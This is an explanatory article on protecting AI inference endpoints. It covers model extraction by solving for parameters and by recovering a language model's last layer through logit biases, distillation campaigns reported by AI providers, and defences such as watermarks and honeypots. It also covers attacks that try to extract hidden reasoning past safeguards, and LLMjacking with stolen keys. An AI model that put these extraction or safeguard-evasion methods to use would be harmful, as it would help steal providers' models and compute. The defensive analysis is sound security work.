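# Model theft and GPU abuse against inference endpoints: authentication, rate limiting and runtime detection with Falco

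## What an inference endpoint is and what an attacker can take from it

An inference endpoint is a network address that accepts prompts and returns a model's outputs. Inference means running a trained AI model. Website chatbots and code editors that complete half-typed functions usually send text to an inference endpoint. Some companies rent endpoints from model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others run a model on their own GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) and let employees or paying customers send it text. Customers normally pay for each token, a short word or a piece of a longer one, that the model reads or writes.

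GPUs are expensive to run and models are expensive to train, so endpoints attract thieves. Some want free use of the GPUs, and others want the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, because whoever holds the weight files can run the model. An attacker can also build a rough copy of a model by collecting enough of its answers. Companies defend themselves with authentication, which establishes who is calling; rate limits, which cap how much each caller may use; and runtime detection, which records what programs on the server do and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Falco is an open-source runtime detection tool that checks system calls (requests from programs to the operating system) against a list of rules. Which attacks each control can catch depends on where the attacks leave traces, and the easiest way to find those traces is to follow one request through the machine.

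### One request, from the customer to the GPU

The example here is a fictional company, but the software and the measurements below are real. The company has trained its own language model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) and sells access to 200 customers. It uses vLLM, an open-source inference server, to load the model and run it on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a group of machines, keeps vLLM running inside a pod, roughly an isolated group of programs. Requests reach vLLM through a gateway, a proxy that checks identity, counts usage and routes them. Each customer has an API key, a secret string sent with every request to identify the account that pays.

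A customer's program opens an encrypted HTTPS connection to the gateway and sends a prompt, the API key and a maximum length for the answer. The gateway decrypts the request, looks up the key, checks that the account has allowance left, and forwards the prompt to vLLM over the company's internal network. vLLM does the same work on a prompt whichever of the 200 customers sent it, although the gateway may pass along a priority level or a label that keeps one customer's cached data apart from another's.

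According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a server with four GPUs runs six processes. One handles web requests and splits the text into tokens. Another, the engine core, keeps the queue, chooses which requests run next and allocates GPU memory. The other four each manage one GPU, load its share of the weights and do the computing. The same document gives the size of a 405-billion-parameter model as about 810 GB, or two bytes per parameter. At that rate, this company's weights take up about 140 GB, or 35 GB on each GPU.

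Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the next steps through the code. The engine core puts the request in a waiting queue, then repeats a loop in which it chooses some requests, runs the model once, adds one new token to each answer, and checks whether any answer is complete. An answer ends when the model produces a special end token, when a stop phrase appears, or when the text reaches its length limit. The web-facing process then attaches the usage figures and sends the answer back, and the gateway records the tokens on the customer's account.

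### Why long prompts and long answers cost more

The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer in a phase called decoding, which takes another full run of the model for each new token. During decoding, the GPU mostly waits for memory, because each run reads all the weights again. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the speed of GPU memory at 1 to 5 TB per second. At 3 TB per second, reading 35 GB of weights takes about 12 milliseconds, so reading weights alone takes about six seconds for a 500-token answer.

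A server that did this for one customer at a time would waste most of its hardware, so vLLM decodes many requests together as a batch, and the whole batch shares each read of the weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to a single warehouse trip that fills many orders. For the simplest case, one GPU and short prompts, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the GPU time per token as the larger of two quantities:

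- reading the weights: p × N / (b × B)
- arithmetic: 2 × N / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the memory speed and C the arithmetic speed. Increasing the batch size reduces the first quantity but doesn't change the second, so GPU time per token falls until the two are equal.

The requests mostly can't share a key-value cache. For every token it processes, the model computes vectors (the keys and values) that all later tokens need, and the server keeps them in GPU memory to avoid computing them again. Each decoding step rereads the request's whole cache and adds an entry to it. Requests that begin with identical text can share the entries for that text. For a model like Llama 3.1 70B, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 320 KiB per token, or about 1.25 GiB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 40 GiB for one of 128,000.

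If the company allows vLLM 85% of the GPU memory, vLLM gets 272 GB, of which the weights take 140 GB. The remaining 130 GB or so holds almost a hundred conversations of 4,000 tokens, or at most three of 128,000. So three very long requests from anyone can push the other customers into the queue.

Timings fit this picture. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, sent prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens to a model on the French developer Mistral's commercial endpoint and fitted an equation to the response times. With I input tokens and O output tokens, the time in milliseconds is roughly

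92 + 0.018 × I + 0.00000027 × I² + 6.71 × O + 0.0000123 × I × O

For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the equation gives 3.7 seconds. A 2,000-token answer to the same prompt raises this to 14 seconds, and a 200,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer raises it to 19. Output takes far more time per token than the prompt does (6.71 milliseconds against a linear rate of 0.018), but a prompt can be long enough to account for most of the total. The equation also has a term for the square of the prompt length, because the model relates each prompt token to all the earlier ones, and this term exceeds the linear one past about 67,000 tokens. The company's own times would differ, since Mistral's model activates only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time, but the same form of equation also fitted the researchers' runs with vLLM on four H100s.

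Energy use is just as lopsided. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, found that with vLLM one output token took 750 to 850 times the energy of one input token. They ran small models on a single GPU, one request at a time, so each output token used more energy than it would on a busy server. Batching spreads the energy across requests, but it also makes token counts a less exact measure of energy use. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran a one-billion-parameter model on batches of 16 requests. When they lengthened the answers from 10 tokens to 512, the energy per output token fell about tenfold, while the total energy rose about fivefold. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to who is using a company's GPUs, and separate counts of input and output tokens are much better, though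 still approximate.

### What there is to take

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour without breaking into the server. Anyone with a valid key can send many thousands of prompts and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation. When the model's owner has not agreed to it, it is a form of model extraction, which means building a copy of a model from its answers. The company loses no files and may even be paid for every token, but it loses some of the advantage it gained by training the model.

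vLLM's GPU processes read the weight files from a disk or cloud storage at startup. To steal them, an attacker needs either code running on the server or a credential for the storage. The attacker gains more this way, because a copy of the weights is the model itself and can run anywhere, without a gateway to count tokens. Copying out 140 GB of weights takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second.

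The last thing an attacker can take is GPU time. One way to do this is LLMjacking, which means running a language model at someone else's expense through stolen credentials or an unprotected endpoint. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made over 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in token costs. A company with its own GPUs would notice slow answers instead of a bill like that, and perhaps a customer disputing an invoice.

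The other option is to break into the server and run a different program on the GPUs, such as a cryptocurrency miner. Manuel Boira Cuevas of the security vendor Sysdig warns that inference servers run with high privileges and constant access to GPUs, so a weakness in one can lead to model theft or large-scale GPU abuse. Sysdig sells protection against these attacks, but the technical point is sound, because vLLM needs access to the GPUs and any code an attacker runs inside vLLM gets the same access.

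### Processes, containers, pods and the kernel

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to files and the network and starts new programs. A process has to make a system call for any of these, and the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the basic interface between applications and the kernel. `openat` opens a file, `execve` starts a program, `connect` opens a network connection, and `read` and `write` move data.

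A container is one or more ordinary processes running within limits that the kernel enforces. According to iximiuz Labs' *Docker Containers vs. Kubernetes Pods*, containers are traditionally built from namespaces, which restrict what the processes can see of the machine, and cgroups, which restrict how much processor time and memory they can use. A pod is the unit that Kubernetes runs, made up of one or more containers. The Kubernetes documentation compares it to a set of containers with shared namespaces and storage volumes.

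Containers of this kind share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a single tool on that machine can record the system calls of every container there, including the one running vLLM.

When a customer sends a prompt, such a tool records vLLM accepting a connection from the gateway, reading some bytes, exchanging messages between its processes and writing some bytes back. It records little of the GPU work in between, which mostly bypasses the kernel. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) explains that Nvidia's driver maps a GPU register, the "doorbell", into the process's own memory. The process starts work on the GPU by writing to that address, without a system call. The kernel takes part in the setup, such as creating the mapping. To catch the submissions themselves, the researchers had to modify the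 kernel driver and make the processor halt the program at every write to the doorbell.

**A query sent with a valid key produces the same system calls whoever sends it, so a Falco rule can't distinguish an attacker's query from an honest customer's.** A long answer may cause more writes than a short one, but honest customers ask for long answers too. Every connection comes from the gateway's address. The bytes inside the calls do differ, and a tool could in principle extract the prompt from them, but the gateway can inspect prompts more easily and link them to a customer.

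An attacker who can run code on the server or reach its files may start a command shell, open the weight files or connect to an unfamiliar address. Each of these actions needs a system call, and an inference server has little reason to do any of them once it has finished loading.

That leaves three places to look for evidence. Identity records list which key or account made a call, when, and from what address. Usage records list requests, tokens and GPU load, plus the prompts if the company keeps them. Kernel events are the system calls on the server. Usage records can hide an attack or suggest one that isn't happening. Help Net Security reports that one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, and according to Boira Cuevas, the attackers in ShadowRay 2.0, a November 2025 campaign, kept their GPU use low for the same reason. A busy GPU is also quite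 normal. Krupp and colleagues measured a median load of 100% in their ordinary test runs.

| Attack | Identity records | Usage records | Kernel events on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model through its answers | Valid keys, perhaps spread over several linked accounts | Many tokens, often with systematic prompts | Nothing unusual |
| Using a stolen API key | A valid key, possibly from a new address | A jump in tokens, though the first tests can be tiny | Nothing unusual |
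| Calling a vLLM server that outsiders can reach without a key | No record of who called | vLLM's token count exceeds the gateway's | Connections from addresses other than the gateway's; otherwise nothing unusual |
| Downloading the weights from cloud storage with a stolen credential | A download under the name of an employee or service | Nothing at the endpoint | Nothing on the inference server |
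| Breaking into the server and copying the weights | Often nothing | Little or nothing | An unexpected process opens the weight files; a large transfer leaves the machine |
| Breaking into the server and mining cryptocurrency | Often nothing | GPU load without matching tokens, unless the miner keeps it low | A new program starts and connects to an outside address |

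## How a model is copied through its answers

Copying a model can mean recovering its parameters or building a different model that behaves much the same. School algebra is enough to recover the parameters of a small model. For large commercial language models, researchers have recovered only the last layer. Companies that want to copy a rival's language model imitate its behaviour instead, collecting millions of its answers.

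### Solving for the parameters of a small model

Logistic regression is about the simplest model that businesses use. A bank might give it a loan applicant's income and debts and get back the probability that the applicant will repay. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With d inputs, x₁ to x_d, the probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + ... + w_d·x_d + b))

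An attacker who can choose the inputs and read p can undo the conversion, because

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + ... + w_d·x_d + b

The attacker knows everything in this line except the d weights and b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough, so long as no equation is a combination of the others. The easy way to make sure of that is to set all the inputs to zero once, which gives b, and then set each input to 1 in turn while the rest stay at zero. This is the whole attack on a model with two inputs:

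| Inputs | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5498 | 0.2 | b = 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ = 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2142 | −1.3 | w₂ = −1.3 − 0.2 = −1.5 |

Florian Tramèr and colleagues published this attack in 2016 and used it on the machine-learning services of Amazon and BigML. Rounding the probabilities does little to prevent it. If the service in the example rounds p to two decimals, the attacker still gets weights of 0.79 and −1.53, which are accurate enough for most purposes.

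If the service returns only "approve" or "reject", the attacker finds one applicant the model approves and one it rejects, tries the point halfway between them, and keeps halving. Twenty queries narrow down the point where the decision changes to about one part in a million of the original distance. The sum is zero at that point, which gives the attacker another linear equation. With d such points, the attacker knows the weights up to a common factor, which doesn't affect any decision. For a model with 50 inputs, hiding the probabilities increases the number of queries needed from 51 to about 1,000.

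None of this applies to a whole language model. The fictional company's model has 70 billion parameters spread across dozens of layers with nonlinear steps in between, and nobody has published a practical way to solve for all of them. The model's last step, however, is linear.

### Recovering a language model's last layer

By the time a language model has worked through a prompt, it has condensed the text into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives one score per token, known as a logit:

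z = W × h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the server picks the next token from those. In a big model, the length of h, or hidden size, is a few thousand, while the vocabulary often exceeds 100,000 tokens. A few thousand numbers therefore determine all the logits, so the logits can't vary independently, and an attacker can exploit that constraint.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden size of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

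| Prompt | Hidden vector (the attacker can't see it) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 4, 2) |

The logits for prompt C are 0.8 times those for A plus 0.4 times those for B, and any further prompt would give another mixture of the same two lists. A matrix of these lists therefore has rank 2, which is the model's hidden size, however many prompts the attacker adds. Against a real model, the attacker collects lists of logits until each new one is a mixture of those already collected. The number of lists needed to reach that point is the hidden size. Rounding errors keep new lists from being exact mixtures, so in practice the attacker looks for the point where the difference suddenly becomes tiny.

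The attacker also recovers the last layer, W, up to a 2 × 2 matrix factor. The logits for A and B, written side by side as columns, equal W × G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden vectors. No query can separate W from G, but this hardly matters, because a model with last layer W × G and hidden vectors multiplied by the inverse of G gives exactly the same answers.

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found the hidden sizes of commercial models from their answers. The endpoints returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to discourage a word. An attacker can force any five tokens onto the list by adding the same large bias to each. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels both the bias and the scaling that softmax applies, leaving the difference between two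 of the model's own logits. If every query includes the same reference token, each one yields four new differences. To find a hidden size of 1,024, the attacker needs the differences for slightly more than 1,024 tokens on slightly more than 1,024 prompts, which takes roughly 260,000 one-token answers.

The researchers copied the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, according to a passage of theirs reprinted in TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets*. The models have hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did not publish, and estimated that copying its full last layer would cost under $2,000.

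The $2,000 buys only a small part of the model. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, W has 128,256 rows and 8,192 columns, a little over a billion numbers, or 1.5% of the parameters. That isn't enough to run the model, but the hidden size helps an outsider guess how large the whole model is, which providers usually keep secret.

OpenAI and Google both added mitigations after the researchers told them about the attack, according to TweakTown. One mitigation is to refuse any request that both sets a bias and asks for probabilities, but this only makes the attack more expensive. An attacker who can set only the bias can increase it until the chosen token replaces the model's most likely token, and the bias at that point equals the gap between their logits. Removing the bias option works better because an outsider then sees only the few most likely tokens, which change from prompt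 to prompt.

The fictional company has to make the same decision, because vLLM lets clients request token probabilities and set logit biases. The company's gateway can reject both by default and allow probabilities only for accounts that need them, such as a customer who classifies documents and wants a confidence score for each label.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a copy, called a surrogate, on the original model's saved answers instead of copying its parameters. The surrogate usually starts as a model with publicly downloadable weights, which already writes fluent text and only needs to learn the skills at which the original is better.

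Training goes through every saved answer one token at a time. At each position, the surrogate assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that the original model produced. The penalty for each token is −ln(probability), so a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, and 0.5 gives 0.69. In its basic form, the entire procedure is to reduce the total penalty over millions of tokens.

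Probabilities make this more efficient. Suppose that after "Take the tablets" the original model gives "with" a probability of 0.5, "twice" 0.3 and "daily" 0.2. A text answer contains just one of these words, so an attacker would have to send the prompt about 100 times to estimate the 0.5 to within about five percentage points. An endpoint that returns probabilities provides all three at once. A company that distils its own model can also train on the model's inner activations. Distillers without permission often have much narrower access, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Limiting the returned probabilities therefore slows distillation as well as protecting the last layer, but it doesn't stop distillation, because text is enough to train on.

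An attacker still has to decide what to ask and how to train the copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six published methods that differ on these points. Four draw prompts from a fixed pool of questions, one wraps pool questions in templates, and one, QEDKS, starts from a few seed questions and keeps generating follow-ups.

The methods also differ in how they train the surrogate. Three use the basic procedure, one of them after cleaning up the text. Of the others, LoRD repeatedly compares the original's answers with the surrogate's current ones. SODA pairs an answer from each model and trains the surrogate to prefer the original's. GAD trains a separate program to tell the two models' answers apart while training the surrogate to fool it.

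Real projects can be much simpler. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* describes a November 2024 paper that Reuters found among more than 300 Chinese documents. In it, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model to get 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive partly because one pays for a hard answer once and can train on it many times.

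Copying a model this way is tempting because it is cheap. If the fictional company charges $2 per million output tokens, a million 500-token answers cost $1,000, plus the price of the prompts. Training the surrogate on them also costs money, but far less than developing a model from scratch.

### The campaigns that providers reported in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their answers to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Companies that want the answers anyway can buy access from resellers who run many accounts under false names. In February 2026, providers started publishing figures on attempts to copy their models. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

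In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated over 16 million exchanges (about 670 per account). One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic published much larger numbers on September 10 in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) give these counts from it, which the table sets beside the February ones:

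| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Z.ai | June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
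| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. SenseTime, also on Anthropic's list, bought records of Claude conversations from a data supplier, so the requests that produced them may not have come from SenseTime's own accounts.

The methods changed between the two reports. In February, Anthropic described prompts that looked harmless individually, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Anthropic could recognise them because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. By the summer, according to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing their own customers' live questions to Claude and keeping the answers as training data. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 such requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts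 and presented the answers to its customers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Some of the relayed text was sensitive, including working login details for an organisation linked to Russia's defence ministry. Real customers' questions are more varied than a distiller's templates, so they should be harder to detect.

The counts in these reports deserve more trust than the names. Anthropic can count requests on its own service, although deciding which accounts belong to one campaign takes some judgement, but it has to infer who was behind them. For DeepSeek, it cited shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request metadata that led to specific researchers at the company. For Moonshot, it cited metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it cited metadata, infrastructure and a match with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new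 model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours, but anyone distilling the models might do the same, so this is weak evidence that MiniMax was responsible. The metadata would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on September 30, 2026, describes attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the working that OpenAI's models produce before an answer and that the company hides from customers. The activity began at a low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted an extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by July 28, when the company says it had fully stopped the campaign.

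OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no technical evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out. OpenAI also wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same operation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't give a success rate, name the models, or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The 16,000 requests are attempts, and an unknown share of them failed.

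The strongest accusation came from the US government. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. They estimate that the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024.

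Some details in the advisory are questionable. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 itself came out in early 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models later, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but either the period or the list must be wrong. The models that Moonshot supposedly copied include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. These problems don't show that the central accusation is false, but they suggest that nobody checked the model lists very carefully.

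China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them groundless. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. In February, the three companies that Anthropic named had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

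Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service. The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and American laboratories routinely distil their own models, but the technique's neutrality does not answer that complaint.

### How close the surrogates get

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a surrogate learned from them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters read its 300 documents and concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, though it can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the result depends partly on how many answers the distiller collects and how much computing power is available for training. It's hard to learn more from the commercial models themselves, because their developers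 also do their own research and an outsider can't tell how much of a model's ability came from someone else's answers.

Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but at a much smaller scale. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, the original was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and the surrogate began as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The attacker saw only text, not probabilities. All six methods had the same budget, normally 1,000 queries, and the researchers also tried 100 and 10,000 queries for four of them. Every method took its prompts from the same pool or built on it. The pool mixed real chat requests with questions on mathematics, science, trivia and common sense. The researchers trained a new surrogate for every combination and tested it on unseen questions.

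They scored capability, which is how well the surrogate does the tasks, separately from fidelity, which is how closely it behaves like the original. If the surrogate gets a sum right that the original gets wrong, its capability goes up and its fidelity goes down. They also measured how much the surrogate repeats itself. The ranking of the six attacks changed with the measure, so no single attack was best.

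I would be careful about applying these results to the campaigns. The benchmark's largest budget was 10,000 queries, and the smallest campaign that Anthropic reported in February used 15 times as many. The original and the surrogate also came from the same model family, which may make copying easier than it would be between unrelated models.

### Whether changing the answers helps

The three American agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. The benchmark covers ten defences, including several ways of doing this. For these tests, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters as the original and a 7-billion-parameter relative as the surrogate. Three of the defences leave the answers unchanged and only try to recognise a copier's prompts, which is a matter for traffic monitoring.

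Three other defences, grouped as anti-distillation, rewrite the answers so that a surrogate trained on them learns less. To test these defences, the researchers compared a surrogate trained on the ordinary answers with one trained on the altered answers, using the same prompts and training for both. How well a defence worked depended on the attack. Many papers on defences report a good result against only a single attack, which is of little use to a provider because it can't choose which method a copier uses.

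Another three defences plant a signal in the answers without making them less useful, and a surrogate trained on those answers picks it up. For example, the owner can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and make the model slightly favour one half. An unrelated model would choose from that half about 50% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is about half a percentage point. If a suspect model chooses from the favoured half 52% of the time, it is four standard deviations above chance, which is good evidence of copying. A reader would not notice the bias in a single answer. The tenth defence, DuFFin, needs no planted signal. It puts test questions to a suspect model and checks whether the answers agree with the original's more than an unrelated model's would. Neither approach prevents copying, and both require the owner to have access to the suspect model.

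A copier can try to remove the signal by rewording the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested this with a paraphrasing program and with translation from English to French and back. They trained surrogates on the reworded text, whereas earlier tests often checked only whether the signal survived in the text itself. Rewording could weaken the signal, but it could also make the surrogate less capable and less faithful to the original model.

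*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defense that leads copiers to ask useless questions and gives them true answers. For each subject, Dai and Dong built a "honeypot" of 1,500 obscure facts, such as details of humoral pathology, the old theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes illness. They kept a fact only if training a test model on it improved that model's score by no more than 0.02. Each fact links to three others. When the system flags a suspected copier, it adds a sentence to its normal answer that mentions one of these topics. If the copier's program picks its next questions from names in previous answers, it will follow the link, and every honeypot answer will lead it to more honeypot topics.

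Each query gets a suspicion score, and the bait appears when the score exceeds 0.6. The score starts at 0.20. A question of eight tokens or more adds 0.15, and words such as "define" and "explain" add at most 0.15. The score also rises during the session by 0.7 times the share of the copier's query budget already used, to a maximum of 0.35. With a budget of 1,000 queries, a copier who asks long questions full of such words crosses the threshold at about the 143rd query.

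Dai and Dong tested this with GPT-4.1 as the original, an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the surrogate, and budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries on medical, financial and legal questions. The honeypot reduced the surrogate's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average, and honest users' results didn't get worse. The effect is small, and the test conditions favoured the honeypot, since a real operator would have to guess a copier's budget. By the formula, a copier with a budget of 1,000 who starts a new session every 100 queries never reaches 0.6, and Dai and Dong acknowledge that splitting up sessions delays the trap. They also expect a weaker effect on copiers who don't choose questions based on earlier answers. Someone who relays customers' questions, as Moonshot allegedly did, would hardly be affected.

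Altered answers can also harm honest customers. If a provider wrongly suspects a hospital of distillation and quietly gives it worse answers, the hospital can't tell. The honeypot is better here because it leaves the main answer unchanged. Copiers may also notice the alterations. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies run quality checks meant to detect such countermeasures.

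### Hiding the reasoning

Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text makes good training material because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI shows customers a summary of the reasoning instead. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI posted on November 20, 2026, describes an experiment on how well this protects a model from being copied. OpenAI trained two surrogates from the same starting model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One was trained with the exact reasoning, and the other with the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer sees.

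After the initial training, the surrogate with the exact reasoning usually did better. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its training is guided by a score for each attempt. The surrogate with the exact reasoning then did better only when both could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI takes this as a sign that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills, but the evidence is mixed. A copier who sees only the normal answers apparently loses little, and may lose nothing if the surrogate has to run with little computing power.

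Hiding a model's reasoning only helps if attackers can't recover it. OpenAI tested two of its own models with automated attacks, directed by six attacker models that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

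If those rates applied to each of the 16,000 requests OpenAI counted in July, about 8,600 would have succeeded under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. The July requests may have been cruder than the test attacks, so the first number is probably too high. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, and they cover only attacks its red team could generate, but a drop from about one in two to one in 500 is still large.

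The safeguards combine training the model to refuse such requests with smaller programs, called classifiers, that screen its inputs and outputs. These safeguards don't affect someone who copies the model using only ordinary answers, so OpenAI relies on finding and closing those accounts. OpenAI reports acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year, with a marked rise over the summer.

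## Using someone else's GPUs through stolen keys and open servers

In LLMjacking, attackers use stolen credentials to run AI models at the account owner's expense. A company that distils a rival's model, by contrast, usually pays for the answers, even if it opens its accounts under false names. Researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024 after watching one such attack. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes how the attackers exploited a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole cloud credentials. They used these to look for Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services, and it contained a reference to a program that lets many people share a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials. Sysdig concluded that the attackers probably meant to sell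 the access.

Brucato also calculated a hypothetical worst case. Bedrock's starting quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and Claude 2 cost an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. Using the full quota would cost $8 a minute in one region, or $11,520 a day, and $46,080 a day across four regions. Some later victims received larger bills.

In 2024, thieves mostly used models that the victim had already enabled. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes how they then began enabling new models themselves, and later selling access on an open black market. Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) told journalists in Warsaw that Google had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 but now saw a whole ecosystem (Infor.pl, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*).

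### Finding a key

Programmers can easily leave API keys in code they publish on GitHub or in settings files on their laptops. Malware known as an infostealer searches infected computers for such files and for session credentials, which keep a user logged in to a website. An attacker who copies a session credential doesn't need the password or the second login step.

Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined a 7 GB batch of stolen data that appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026 and came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Kirk's team at Okta, which sells login software, found thousands of unexpired session credentials for technology and AI services in the data, along with dozens of valid API keys. The fictional company can't prevent this kind of theft, because each of its 200 customers keeps a copy of its own key, so it can only limit what a stolen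 key can be used for.

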